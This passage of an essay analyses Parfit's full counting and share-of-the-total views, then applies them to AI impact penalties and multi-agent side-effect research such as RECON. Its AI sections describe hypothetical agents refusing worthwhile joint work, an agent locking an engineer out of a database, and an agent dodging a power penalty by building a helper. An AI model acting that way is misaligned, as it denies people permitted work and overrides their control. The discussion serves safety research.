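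How much punishment someone deserves is a further question, and the draft distinguishes two answers. On what Parfit calls the Causal View, guilt depends partly on how much harm a person caused. On the Kantian View, it depends only on what he intended and tried to do, so a would-be murderer who misses by luck is as guilty as one who succeeds. Parfit preferred the Kantian View, although he doubted that anybody deserves anything. If he was right to prefer it, neither 100 records nor 50 measures the engineer's guilt, and one would have to ask what she had reason to believe about the script when she skipped the test. On the Causal View, the amount of harm matters, so somebody has to decide how much of it to attribute to her. The rescue missions don't settle that, because they don't raise the question of guilt.

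### Who saved the boy?

A dispute about charity shows how easily people confuse these questions. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, has written that a few thousand dollars can save a life. The philosopher Leif Wenar attacked him for it in Wired. Wenar tells the reader to picture the person supposedly rescued, perhaps a young boy in Malawi, and asks, "Do you really deserve all the credit for 'saving his life'?" He points out that the people who developed bed nets also made a difference, as did the boy's mother, who trusted the aid workers and used the net they gave her.

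An early response, *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique of Effective Altruism*, accused Wenar of caring more about who takes credit for things than about what people do. In a later essay, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), the blogger behind Bentham's Bulldog classes Wenar's complaint as the first of the mistakes Parfit identified and considers the matter closed, since "Parfit settled the dispute in 1984".

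The blogger offers a simpler case than the rescue missions. You can get a man to tell his friend to pull three children out of ponds, or you can buy a rope and pull out two children yourself. The rope comes from a vending machine, so no seller can claim a share. You, the man and his friend all contribute to the first rescue, so your share is one child, while your share with the rope is two. If you choose the larger share, you buy the rope and a third child drowns.

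This is a good argument against choosing by shares, but it isn't clear that Wenar recommended doing so. The passage the blogger quotes asks what the donor *deserves*. It doesn't divide anything or advise anyone where to give. One reader made this objection in the comments, saying that Wenar was talking about how to divide a fixed amount of credit fairly, whereas Parfit's view is a rule for making decisions. The blogger answered that Wenar was responding to MacAskill's claim that your action saved a life, which has nothing to do with social credit. Elsewhere in the discussion, the blogger explained that by "credit" he meant only the strength of a person's reasons to act.

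The blogger is right about the donor's decision. To decide whether to give, she needs to know what will happen if she does and what will happen if she doesn't. If nobody else would have paid for the net, the boy will live if she gives and die if she doesn't, and the mother's good sense doesn't reduce the difference her gift makes. So if Wenar meant that the donor should value her gift at a fraction of a life when deciding whether to give, Parfit's argument refutes him.

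But Wenar's words also fit a more modest complaint, that donors shouldn't talk as if they had rescued the boy by themselves. Full counting supports that complaint, since it counts one life for the mother too. Another reader thought it odd to suppose that a donor who says "my donation saved a life" takes anything away from the mother. The donor would do so only if credit were a fixed amount, like prize money. Then the donor could not have all of it, and dividing it would require a rule, which Parfit's argument doesn't provide or rule out.

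### Are shares ever a guide to choice?

The blogger knew of no paper that had defended the Share-of-the-Total View since Parfit's criticism. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, came close to defending it. The post warned that careless reasoning about counterfactuals leads people to miscount their contributions and make worse decisions, and called the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value where people cooperate. A commenter objected that the Shapley value could imply that a bystander should push paramedics aside and perform CPR himself, even if he knew he would injure the patient's spine. He would get credit for the case in which the paramedics were absent, although they were standing next to him. The post's author accepted that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" and edited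 the post.

A better argument for shares is that full counts are hard to work out. One of the blogger's readers imagined two charities. The first saves a life for $3,000. The second needs $300,000 to save two lives, and 99 other people will each give it $3,000 if and only if you do. By a naive full count, your $3,000 saves two lives at the second charity and one at the first. By equal division, it saves 0.02 of a life at the second. The reader was sure the first charity was the better choice.

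The blogger replied that the answer depends on what the other 99 would otherwise do with their money. If they would give it to the first charity, your choice is between saving 100 lives and saving two, and full counting favours the first charity by far more than equal division does. If they would burn the money, the second charity is better, by two lives to one, and dividing the total would mislead you. The reader thought that following such chains of counterfactuals to the end solves the problem in theory but often takes too much computation, which is why people turn to shares. This is a reason to use a share as a rough estimate when one knows little about the others, but not to trust it over a full count when one knows what they will do, as Parfit's rescuers do.

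Shares can also be accurate when every contribution has the same effect regardless of how many others there are. Parfit quotes a principle from Jonathan Glover that covers harms that are a matter of degree. Under this principle, if it takes a hundred acts like mine to cause a detectable harm, I have caused a hundredth of that harm. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, and they tell themselves that nobody has done any harm, because no villager would notice the loss of one bean. Glover's principle makes each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Full counting gives the same result, since a bandit who stayed at home would have left the villagers a hundred more beans, enough to fill one bowl.

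In a 2011 article, the philosopher John Nolt used the same kind of division to estimate the harm done by an average American's greenhouse gas emissions from the harm done by Americans as a group. If each extra tonne does about as much harm as the last, an average like this is a sound guide to what one person should do.

In his draft, Parfit explains when the average contribution differs from the effect of one more act. He imagines a crowd of people who each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for wounded men in the desert. Until the cart is full, every pint adds a pint to what the men will drink, and the average contribution is also one pint. But the cart holds only a thousand pints. If a 1,001st person pours in her pint, a pint overflows, and the men drink no more than if she had drunk hers herself. Equal division would still credit her with 1,000/1,001 of a pint.

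## When each counts correctly and the group still does worse

Parfit's rescuers know what everybody else will do. Full counting looks less safe when everyone in a group has to decide at once and counts the same way. Sempere raises this problem in *Shapley values* with a case of twenty people. They can all join a project that yields 100 units of good in total but fails if anyone is missing, or each can do a separate project that yields 10, for a total of 200. Sempere claims that if each person maximised her full count, all twenty would choose the joint project and end up with the lower total.

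Whether they would depends on what each of them expects from the others. Here are the totals as one of the twenty would work them out:

| What the other nineteen do | Total if she joins | Total if she works alone |
|---|---|---|
| All join | 100 | 10 |
| Eighteen join, one works alone | 10 | 20 |
| All work alone | 190 | 200 |

If the other nineteen join, she should join too, because without her the joint project fails and only her own 10 units remain. If they work alone, joining would waste her effort and reduce the total from 200 to 190. Both patterns are therefore stable, because nobody can raise the total by changing only her own choice. Full counting permits the worse pattern but doesn't require it. Sempere's conclusion follows only if each person assumes the other nineteen will join.

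If p is the probability that all nineteen join, joining is worth 100p on average and working alone is worth 10, so she should join only if p is above 10%. If the nineteen decide independently, each has to be about 89% likely to join for p to reach 10%. If each is 85% likely to join, p is below 5%, and she should work alone.

Equal division gives the right answer here without guesswork. Her share of the joint project is 5, less than the 10 her own project is worth, so she works alone, and so does everyone else. In the Second Rescue Mission, a rescuer who reasons the same way compares 25 lives with 50 and leaves a hundred people to die. The two choices look alike to the person making them, since each is between a necessary part in something large and a separate project worth more than her share. They differ in what the others could do instead. Each of Sempere's nineteen has a project worth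 10, while Parfit's other three rescuers would save nobody.

Equal division ignores that difference. It works for the twenty because their alternatives are identical, so comparing 100/20 with 10 is the same as comparing 100 with 200. It also works only if everyone uses it. If nineteen people have committed to the joint project and the twentieth leaves because her share is too small, the total falls from 100 to 10.

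### Counting what the others would really do

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* answers a smaller version of the objection. Four people can save 100 lives together, as in the Second Rescue Mission, but each of them could instead save 50 alone. If each counts 100 lives for joining and 50 for acting alone, it seems that all four will join and save 100 people when they could have saved 200.

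The blogger replies that each rescuer has to ask what the other three would really do. If they would abandon the joint mission once she did, she is choosing between 100 lives and 200, and she should stay away. If they will work alone whatever she does, joining would save 150 and staying away 200, so again she should stay away. She should join only if the other three will join regardless, because then 100 people live if she joins and 50 if she doesn't. (The essay gives these last two figures as 200 and 100, which is a slip.)

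This is right about each person's choice, but how much it helps the group depends on whether the others would follow her out. The blogger thinks they presumably would, and they might if they can see her leave and still have time to change their plans. Suppose all of Sempere's twenty are in the joint project and one leaves openly. The project fails and the total drops to 10, but each further departure now adds 10, so the other nineteen all have a reason to go. If she foresees this, she compares 200 with 100 and leaves. If the others can't see her go, or can't change course in time, her departure lowers the total by 90 units. At least eleven people would have to leave together before the total rose above 100.

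The advice to count what the others would do doesn't help someone who can neither predict nor influence them. Suppose one of the four rescuers thinks it equally likely that the other three will all join or all work alone. Then an average of 125 people would be saved whether that rescuer joins or works alone. If each of the four decided by tossing a coin, they would save about 106 people on average.

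In his 1988 draft, Parfit argues that this kind of problem is usually easy for people who know that they all want the best outcome. When there is only one best pattern of acts, it stands out, so each person can expect the others to aim for it and can safely do the same. He borrows the idea from Thomas Schelling, who called such an option "salient". The salient option need not be the best one. In one of Parfit's examples, two rescuers who can't communicate must each choose among three acts. If both choose the first, they save nine people. If both choose the second, or both the third, they save ten. If their choices differ, they save nobody. They should both choose the first act, which stands out because it is the only one that would save nine. If they aimed for ten, each would have to guess which of two acts the other would choose.

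Sometimes neither option stands out. If two people succeed only when both press a button or both leave it alone, and either would do equally well, whether they match is a matter of luck. Dividing the total wouldn't help them, because their shares are the same either way. Good evidence can also point to the worse pattern. Parfit imagines a credible joker who persuades each person that the other will choose the inferior act. Each then does the right thing given what she believes, and together they get the inferior result. A long habit could have the same effect. If the twenty had run their joint project for years, each would have good reason to expect the others to continue.

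Parfit answers that people would sometimes gain by ignoring their beliefs about what others will do, but would lose more often. That seems right as a general policy, but it does little to help a group that has already settled into the worse pattern and needs a way to change it.

### A duty to ask about the group

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit proposed a principle for these cases, (C9). According to (C9), a person may choose the best act open to her, given what the others do, and still not do what she ought. She ought also to ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better. If she does, and she could persuade the group to do better, she ought to persuade it.

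A member of the joint project therefore also has to compare what the group produces with what it could produce. Her own participation makes a difference of 100 units, because the project would fail without her, yet the twenty members together produce 100 units less than they could. Both figures are correct, but she will miss the group's shortfall if she considers only the difference she makes herself.

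Still, (C9) adds less to full counting than it appears to, because persuading people is one of the acts a person can choose. If she could get everyone to leave by calling a meeting, the meeting would raise the total from 100 to 200. Under full counting she should call it, provided she had considered it. Even with a one in ten chance of success, the meeting would be worth 10 units on average, as much as a separate project. (C9) is useful as a reminder, to people who compare only joining with leaving, that they could also try to persuade others. Where nobody can persuade anybody, it adds nothing, and Parfit accepted that some co-ordination problems would need more complicated claims.

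### Harms that nobody's act makes worse

Parfit thought a principle about groups was needed even more in cases where, unlike in the joint project, no individual makes a difference. In one such case, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. If only one of them had not fired, the man would still have died. Parfit's principle (C6) measures harm by the difference an act makes, so it implies that neither X nor Y harms him. If an act could be wrong only because of the difference it made, neither would have acted wrongly, which is absurd.

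Parfit kept (C6) and added (C7). Under (C7), an act can be wrong even though it harms no one, if it belongs to a set of acts that do harm people in combination. Likewise, a person sometimes ought to do something that makes nobody better off by itself, if that act and others jointly bring a benefit.

This requires a way to decide who is in the group. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire played no part in his death. Parfit therefore added (C8), which picks out the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, in this case X and Y.

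(C8) also implies that some people we might expect to be blameworthy are not. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save somebody else's life, but only by doing something that will kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y does it because the man is about to die anyway. If X hadn't used the poison, Y would not have acted, so the smallest group consists of X alone. Y kills the man in the ordinary sense, but does what he ought to do.

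The rule has a problem when more people are involved. Suppose five people stand on the platform that raises the miners' lift, although four would be enough. None of them makes a difference alone, but if any two had stayed away, the miners would have drowned. There are ten such pairs, so (C8) doesn't identify one group as the group that saved them. Parfit conceded that he needed a further claim for this case.

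(C7) also doesn't provide a number. If two engineers run the same faulty script at the same moment and lose 100 customer records, each engineer's full count is still zero. Under (C7), the company can say that both acted wrongly, but not how much of the loss to attribute to either.

### Does taking part matter in itself?

The part of (C7) about benefits creates a more serious difficulty, because it seems to give the spare rescuer in the First Rescue Mission a reason to join. If she steps onto the platform, she becomes one of a group who together save a hundred people. Parfit thought she should go elsewhere and save ten others, because the miners don't need her. Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that Parfit's positions are inconsistent. On Eggleston's reading, Parfit rejects the Share-of-the-Total View because it gives her a reason to take part in a rescue that will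 succeed without her. Yet he condemns the two shooters for taking part in a killing that would have happened even if one of them hadn't fired.

One could try to defend Parfit by describing the sets of acts more carefully. The best set open to the five rescuers has four of them on the platform and the fifth saving the other ten, so (C7) need not imply that she should join the four. Eggleston replies that (C7), read this way, no longer implies that participation matters. Anyone who did hold that participation matters could still go wrong in the First Rescue Mission.

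Björn Petersson defends Parfit in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* by questioning how much the charge proves. Someone can think that participation counts for something without thinking that it counts for as much as a share of the lives saved. A rescuer could see some merit in joining the others and still think that ten lives matter more. Eggleston treats participation as one factor among several and says it need not be decisive.

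This removes the contradiction but leaves the weight of participation unspecified, and even a very small weight causes problems. If standing uselessly on the platform were worth a thousandth of a life, the fifth rescuer should stand there rather than prevent an injury that mattered slightly less. Letting participation matter only when everything else is equal would avoid this result.

Petersson has a second argument, which doesn't rely on participation. On his account, each shot is wrong because it starts a process that would kill the man unless something else killed him first or at the same time. He calls this a causal tendency. It is a fact about the effects of that particular shot, so X need not be guilty by association with Y. The account also explains who belongs to a group when its members have nothing to do with each other. When the cod stock off Newfoundland collapsed, each crew may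 have been right that the fish would have disappeared just as quickly without its catch. The crews were linked because each had done something that tended to deplete the stock.

Petersson also finds a gap in (C7). To apply Parfit's own test for harm to the pair of shots, we have to say what would have happened if the pair had not occurred. Perhaps neither man would have fired, or perhaps just one would have, and the victim would be dead anyway. The claim that X and Y together harm him assumes the first alternative, and Petersson thinks that choice is arbitrary.

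Petersson says that someone who condemns the shooters could count a tendency against an act that makes nothing worse, but he doesn't claim that everyone must. He imagines that X's shot also saves another person's life. X then acts rightly, but if he could have saved that person without firing at the doomed man, he should have. The tendency only has to break ties to support that judgement, so the judgement is compatible with sending the fifth rescuer elsewhere.

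Gunnemyr (2021) argues in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* that a person can have a reason to act because her act makes a good outcome more secure, even if the outcome will occur without her. For the fifth rescuer, this may be a much stronger reason than a tie-breaker, but only if the lift could fail without her. Suppose each person on the platform has an independent 3% chance of slipping off. With four people, the lift works about 88.5% of the time. With five, it still works if one slips, so it works about 99.2% of the time. Her joining then saves 10.6 lives on average, slightly more than the ten she could save elsewhere. If the risk of slipping is 2%, her joining saves 7.4 on average, and she should save the ten instead. Full counting already includes this sort of security, and it gives her no further reason to join when the others are certain to succeed.

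### Back to single acts

The philosopher Frank Jackson rejected (C7) altogether. According to Petersson, Jackson held that consequentialists should consider only the effects of single acts. If X holds fire, Y kills the man by himself, so the only change is who did the killing, which consequentialists don't usually think matters. Eggleston replied that consequentialists can call an act wrong for belonging to a harmful set. Petersson partly agrees, but doubts they would condemn a person merely for belonging to a group if his own act had no link to the harm.

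Jackson also compares the poison case with one in which Y has no one else to save. X has again poisoned the man, and Y kills him painlessly before the poison takes effect. Parfit says that Y acts wrongly here, because he and X together harm the man. Jackson objects that Y benefits somebody in both cases, since the poisoned man escapes a painful death. Petersson answers that the man is neither better nor worse off. But Parfit himself writes that the pain Y spares the man outweighs the few minutes of life he loses, which is a net benefit. Jackson therefore seems to have the better of this exchange, and whatever is wrong with Y's act is hard to find in its consequences.

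It is easier to find in what Y intended and had reason to believe. Jackson pointed out that in real life neither shooter could be sure the other would hit. If each has a 10% chance of missing, the second shot raises the victim's chance of dying from 90% to 99%. And if they planned the killing together, each made it more likely that the other would fire.

Parfit had reached much the same position in his 1988 draft, where he gave up the appeal to groups. He writes that, given all the facts, X and Y together acted wrongly although neither did individually, much as people who are each weak can be strong together. Each is still to blame if he had reason to think he was killing someone. Parfit also denies that there is a fixed amount of blame to share out, so two murderers don't each deserve half the blame that one acting alone would.

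(C7) is then of little use in deciding what one person should do. A group can still do worse than it could have, even if no member could have improved matters alone. The hard cases are those in which each member knows for certain that acting alone won't help. When pollution is overdetermined, Parfit advises people to aim for the better outcome if doing so requires no sacrifice and there is any chance that enough others will do the same. If there is no such chance, and acting alone would only be a sacrifice, he doesn't claim that anyone should make it.

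A Newfoundland skipper who was sure that other boats would take any fish he left could have used that to justify fishing on. An official setting a quota for the whole fleet could not reason this way, because her decision covered all the boats and the entire stock depended on it.

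## How full counting stops an AI from joining useful work

The Newfoundland skipper could excuse a harmful act because his own boat seemed to make no difference. When contributions are jointly necessary, full counting creates the opposite problem. It assigns the entire harm to each contributor, and a contributor that weighs that harm against its own small gain will stay out of work that is worth doing.

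In an invented case, a company hires five firms to move its customer records to a new system, and each firm uses an AI agent for its part. The move fails if any agent drops out. It is worth 20 units to each firm, or 100 in total, and carries an expected harm of 30, because customers may lose access to their accounts for a while. Each agent weighs its own firm's gain against the whole harm:

20 − 30 = −10

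All five refuse, and a net benefit of 70 is lost. The result comes from arithmetic and not from an experiment, but it holds generally. Let gᵢ be the gain of contributor i and h the harm. The task is worthwhile if

g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ ≥ h

but it goes ahead only if

gᵢ > h for every contributor i

When the gains are equal, their total has to exceed n times the harm. Five contributors need a total gain of more than 150 to accept a harm of 30, and twenty need more than 600. A single agent that did the whole move for a gain of 100 would accept the harm of 30, but five agents splitting the same work would not, even though the total benefit and harm are the same.

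### Full harm, partial benefit

Full counting doesn't cause this refusal by itself. If any one agent stayed out, no firm would gain anything, so full counting credits each agent with the whole benefit of 100. An agent that uses this figure calculates 100 − 30 = 70 and joins. Parfit's principle (C6) requires the same calculation, since it adds up everyone's benefits and losses.

The trouble comes from counting the benefit and the harm differently. Suppose an agent counts a fraction a of the total benefit G and a fraction b of the harm h. It joins if

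aG > bh

If a and b are equal, they cancel, and the agent joins exactly when the benefit exceeds the harm. Equal division of both passes this test, because 20 − 6 is positive whenever 100 − 30 is. The five agents refused because they counted a fifth of the benefit and all of the harm. Even one agent that counts this way can stop four others that don't. (Matching fractions only settle whether to join or do nothing. When an agent could do something else instead, it needs the full counts, as in Parfit's rescue missions.)

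An impact penalty can easily introduce the same mismatch. In the objective U = u − μR, u covers the task the designer gave this agent, while R covers changes in the whole world. Armstrong and Levinstein's upper limit on u makes this worse, because beyond a certain point, extra value from the joint task cannot offset the penalty. A fixed impact limit ignores the benefit completely, so an agent that may cause at most 10 units of harm will refuse to help with the move whether it is worth 100 or 10,000.

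A penalty on all change can stop even an agent that counts the whole benefit, because the benefit is also a change in the world. If R includes both the 100 units of benefit and the 30 of harm, and μ is 1, then U is 100 − 130 = −30. In *Worrying about the Vase*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) discusses this problem and quotes an example from Taylor and colleagues. An AI that builds a house for a homeless family shouldn't tear down the neighbours' houses for materials, which would be a large side effect. But the house is meant to improve the family's social and economic position, which is also a large effect. So the AI's designers can't just tell it to avoid large effects.

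In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue that three leading methods fail to distinguish good high-impact acts from bad ones. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. The future tasks method rewards it for keeping later tasks possible, compared with a world in which it had stayed idle from the start. Schimpf and Fluri thought this failure mattered especially where several agents are active, since people might want a well-behaved AI to intervene against a dangerous one. They ran no experiments to support their argument.

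### Turning down the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein saw that a low-impact AI might be useless and considered several remedies. The most obvious is to start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI acts.

In the five-firm case, the agents join once μ falls below 20/30, or two thirds. For five equal contributors to take up every worthwhile task, μ has to be as low as one fifth. But an agent with that setting is dangerous when it works alone, because it would cause 99 units of harm for a gain of 20 (20 − 99/5 is slightly above zero). The right value of μ therefore depends on how many contributors are necessary, which the designer may not know in advance.

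Armstrong and Levinstein had other reasons to distrust this remedy. The safe range might be so narrow that the designers lower μ a million times while the AI still does nothing, and the next step makes it dangerous. There might also be no safe range. If people notice that the AI has done anything, the news could affect economic policy or the future development of AI, so the AI could avoid a large impact only by doing nothing.

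*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds that designers may misjudge where the safe range ends, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designers don't. The paper suggests treating impact as investors treat risk. An agent would avoid high-impact acts whose value is low or uncertain, such as restraining a person whom it expects to commit a crime, but it could accept a high impact for a large enough benefit. This approach would help the five agents only if each counted the benefit to all five firms. An agent that counted only its own firm's 20 units would still see the move as a high-impact act of low value.

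Another remedy is to exempt the designers' intended effect from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people can't list every harm in advance but usually know what they are trying to achieve. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and its owners announce later whether the advice was good. The penalty then compares only worlds in which they announce success. In one, the AI chose the stock. In the other, the AI was off and a random selector chose the same stock, with a probability of one in a thousand. Since the owners get rich in both worlds, their wealth adds nothing to the penalty R, which measures only the other differences between the two worlds.

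This is harder to apply to joint work. If the agent's contribution is strictly necessary, there is no world in which the move succeeds without it. The designers would have to install a substitute, like the random stock selector, with at least a small chance of success.

The exemption can also cover too much. If customers would lose access to their accounts no matter who carried out the move, the harm of 30 occurs in both worlds and drops out of R along with the benefit. The agent would then join even if the harm were 300. Armstrong and Levinstein's asteroid scheme allows a wanted effect in a different way, by having each AI assume that the other is switched off.

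TurnTrout suggests that an agent could also ask a person to approve a forbidden change if it finds that the ban blocks many useful plans. He would make the agent indifferent to the answer so that it doesn't manipulate that person. Someone who knew what the move was worth to all five firms could then approve it, even though none of the agents would do so based on its own figures.

### Dividing the harm instead

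The five agents also join if they divide the harm equally. Each counts 6 units of harm against a gain of 20, which leaves a net gain of 14. If every contributor follows this rule, no net-harmful task can go ahead, because gains that each exceed an equal share of the harm must add up to more than the total harm.

The rule can still block worthwhile tasks when the gains are unequal. Suppose one firm gains 96 from the move and the other four gain 1 each. The total is still 100 and the harm is still 30, but four of the agents calculate 1 − 6 = −5 and refuse.

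The firm with the large gain could solve this by paying each of the others 6 units. They would then have 7 − 6 = 1 each, and it would keep 96 − 24 − 6 = 66. Payments can't help if each agent subtracts the whole harm of 30 from its own firm's gain. The five results then sum to 100 − 5 × 30 = −50, and payments between firms don't change that sum, so at least one agent always refuses.

Dividing the harm is riskier when a partner ignores it. Suppose an AI agent gains 20 from a joint act and its human partner gains 5, but the act does 30 units of harm to someone else. Both contributions are necessary. The AI counts half the harm, calculates 20 − 15 = 5, and joins. If the human counted her half, she would calculate 5 − 15 = −10 and stop the act. But she doesn't care about the harm, so she joins for her gain of 5, and together they gain 25 while doing 30 units of harm.

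| | Net value | Own gain − whole harm | Own gain − equal share of harm | Whole gain − whole harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal gains of 20 | +70 | −10: all refuse | +14: all join | +70: all join |
| Gains of 96, 1, 1, 1, 1 | +70 | −29 for four: blocked | −5 for four: blocked | +70: all join |
| AI with an indifferent human | −5 | −10: AI refuses | +5: AI joins | −5: AI refuses |

An agent that counts half the harm relies on its partner to weigh the other half. In the last row, nobody weighs the other half, although the AI alone could have prevented all 30 units of harm by refusing. The agents that weighed only their own gain against the whole harm got this case right and the other two wrong.

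Only the last column is right in every row, but it requires an agent to estimate what everyone else gains. It also allows a large enough claimed benefit to justify any harm. Designers usually use impact penalties because they don't trust the AI's goals, so they have a reason to count harm more strictly than benefit. Naiff and Goel accept some overestimation of impact because it only makes the agent less useful. That may be reasonable for an agent working alone or with one partner. In a team of twenty necessary agents with equal gains, the same overestimate would block any task whose total benefit was less than twenty times the harm.

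### Agents that restrain their partners

An agent can also avoid a joint harm by joining the task and stopping its partners from causing their part of it. Turner called this clinginess.

He noticed the problem in his own proposal, which he calls whitelisting. The designer shows the agent examples of acceptable changes to objects, and the agent is penalized for any other change. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases on its way to a goal. An agent with a whitelist broke none, as long as its sensors weren't too noisy. But other people's actions could also trigger a penalty, so the agent's easiest way to avoid one might be to put everything breakable where nobody could touch it.

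TurnTrout uses a forest fire to show why it is hard to limit an agent's responsibility to its own acts. A person might light the fire, persuade somebody else to light it, provoke somebody into lighting it without meaning to, or set off a long chain of events that ends with a stranger lighting it. He sees no clear point in this series at which her responsibility would end if she knew all the consequences of her actions. Full counting has no such point either, because in each case the fire would not have happened without her. People treat remote effects as outside their control partly because they can't predict them. A more capable AI could predict more of them, and would have more to gain from controlling what others do.

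The coding agent from the deleted-records case illustrates the incentive. Suppose a finished script is worth 20 units to the agent, and there is a 40% chance that the engineer will misuse it and lose 100 records, each worth 1 unit. With full counting, handing over the script is worth 20 − (0.4 × 100) = −20 on average, and refusing is worth 0. Now suppose the agent can revoke the engineer's access to the database, with an impact penalty of 5. Handing over the script and locking her out is worth 20 − 5 = 15, so the agent does both.

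Equal division doesn't remove this incentive. It raises the value of handing over the script from −20 to 0, but the lockout is still worth 15. If the measure puts the lockout's impact above 20, the agent has no reason to choose it, but with full counting the agent then refuses to write the script. Designers who want it to write the script and leave the engineer alone have to change something else, such as how the agent counts the engineer's decisions.

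The baseline determines whose acts the agent has a motive to prevent. Naiff and Goel set aside the starting-state baseline because it encourages interference, as when it led an agent to take the sushi off the belt. With an inaction baseline, the agent may still have a motive to stop people from reacting to what it does.

If the count leaves out other parties' acts, the agent can work through those parties, which need not be people. Naiff and Goel summarise Armstrong's research on penalties that discourage an agent from increasing its own power. The agent can get around such a penalty by building an independent helper, because the penalty is based only on what the agent itself could do.

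### Splitting a joint penalty by blame

Early research on side effects mostly dealt with one agent at a time. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) listed settings with several agents as an open question and noted that one agent might be able to reverse another's damage. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues) later proposed a way for agents to coordinate to reduce such harms. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) argues that the calculations this requires become unmanageable in large teams, and proposes dividing the penalty instead.

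They consider robots that do little or no harm individually but cause harm in combination. In a warehouse, for example, one robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor is no trouble, but several at once block the way for human workers. Their method has four steps:

1. Each robot works out the best policy for its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty that results when all the robots follow these policies. It needs a model of the side effects, which designers can supply or the monitor can learn from human feedback.
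3. If the penalty is above a set tolerance, an algorithm called RECON divides it among the robots according to blame.
4. Each robot works out a new policy that puts its task first and reduces its own penalty second.

To assign blame, RECON asks how far each robot could have reduced the joint penalty by changing something under its control, such as the size of its shelf, while everything else stayed the same. It considers only features that affect the harm, and only situations that the robots could actually reach. Let R(s) be the joint penalty in situation s, and let min R(s′) be the lowest penalty that robot i could have brought about. R* is the largest joint penalty possible in any situation, and ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. RECON first calculates

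bᵢ = ½ × (R* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′))

and then scales the results so that they add up to the joint penalty:

Bᵢ = R(s) × bᵢ / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

The term R(s) − min R(s′) resembles a full count, but the second formula turns the results into shares of the total. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say robots already doing their best to avoid harm receive less blame than others.

Robots that made no difference to the outcome still receive some of the blame. Suppose two robots with large shelves block a corridor, causing a penalty of 10, and either could have prevented it by carrying a small shelf. A third robot already has a small shelf and can't reduce the penalty. If R*, the worst possible penalty, is also 10, then b is 10 for each of the first two robots and 5 for the third, so their shares of the blame are 4, 4 and 2. If R* is 100, the shares are about 3.4, 3.4 and 3.1. The further the actual penalty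 is below the worst possible one, the closer the shares are to equal.

These shares can't make a robot refuse its task, because the robot never weighs them against the task. It first finds the policies that are best for its task, or within a fixed margin of the best if its designer allows one, and then chooses the one with the smallest penalty. The five firms' agents would all join under this rule, but they would also join if the expected harm were 1,000. Rustagi and Saisubramanian intend the method for settings in which finishing the task matters more than avoiding side effects, so it suits minor side effects, such as a blocked corridor, better than serious ones, such as a deleted customer database.

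### What the experiments tested

Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated three settings, with five versions of each. One was the warehouse. In another, underwater robots modelled on salps (small sea animals) collected chemical samples from the seabed and could damage coral if several carried samples near it. In the third, based on the video game *Overcooked*, a fifth of the robots cleaned a kitchen while the rest made soup, and handling soup ingredients near smelly rubbish bins caused the harm.

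The experiments compared RECON with robots that ignored side effects and with adapted versions of two earlier methods, Difference Reward and Considerate Reward. Difference Reward judges a robot by how the joint result would change if the robot were absent or acted otherwise. Considerate Reward combines a robot's own task reward with a term for its effect on others, and treats the other robots as part of the environment. The experiments also tested two extended versions of RECON, which learn to predict penalties in situations that the original policies didn't produce. One of them also learns from the counterfactual situations used to assign blame.

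With 25 robots, they changed the policies of the most-blamed robots first and reduced side effects without changing most of the team. Some harm could remain even after every robot changed its policy, because the best way to do a task sometimes made harm unavoidable. In further simulations with different numbers of robots, half of each team changed policy. RECON and both extended versions produced lower penalties than the other methods in all three settings.

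They also tested the extended RECON, which learns from counterfactuals, on two real wheeled robots, using a map where some side effects were unavoidable. The last column below gives the share of situations the robots encountered that involved a side effect. The other columns give the computing time for simulated teams of 100.

| Method | Underwater (min) | Kitchen (min) | Warehouse (min) | Side effects, two real robots |
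|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring side effects | – | – | – | 40.3% |
| Considerate Reward | 1.1 | 121.3 | 9.1 | 46.8% |
| Difference Reward | 2.9 | 174.4 | 10.0 | 38.9% |
| RECON | 4.0 | 205.1 | 12.4 | – |
| Extended RECON with counterfactuals | 5.7 | 288.0 | 19.0 | 10.3% |

The extended method reduced side effects by about three quarters compared with ignoring them, but took more computing time. Considerate Reward did worse than ignoring side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to the small team, in which lower joint penalties made each robot less cautious.

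In the paper's formula for its adapted version of Difference Reward, a robot's blame is the current penalty minus the *largest* penalty the robot could have caused, whereas RECON subtracts the smallest. The adapted version therefore measures how much worse the robot could have made things, which is different from the robot's full count, so its weak results in the experiments don't show that full counting works badly.

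The simulated harms also differed from the harm in the five firms' case. The penalty rose with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor added very little. With natural logarithms and scaling factors of 1, ten robots cause a penalty of ln(11), or about 2.40. Removing one robot reduces the penalty by only about 0.095, so the ten full counts sum to about 0.95, less than half the total. Full counting would make each robot not cautious enough here, whereas it made the five firms' agents too cautious. The simulations show that RECON can reduce a harm that is partly overdetermined, but they don't test whether it helps when every contribution is necessary.

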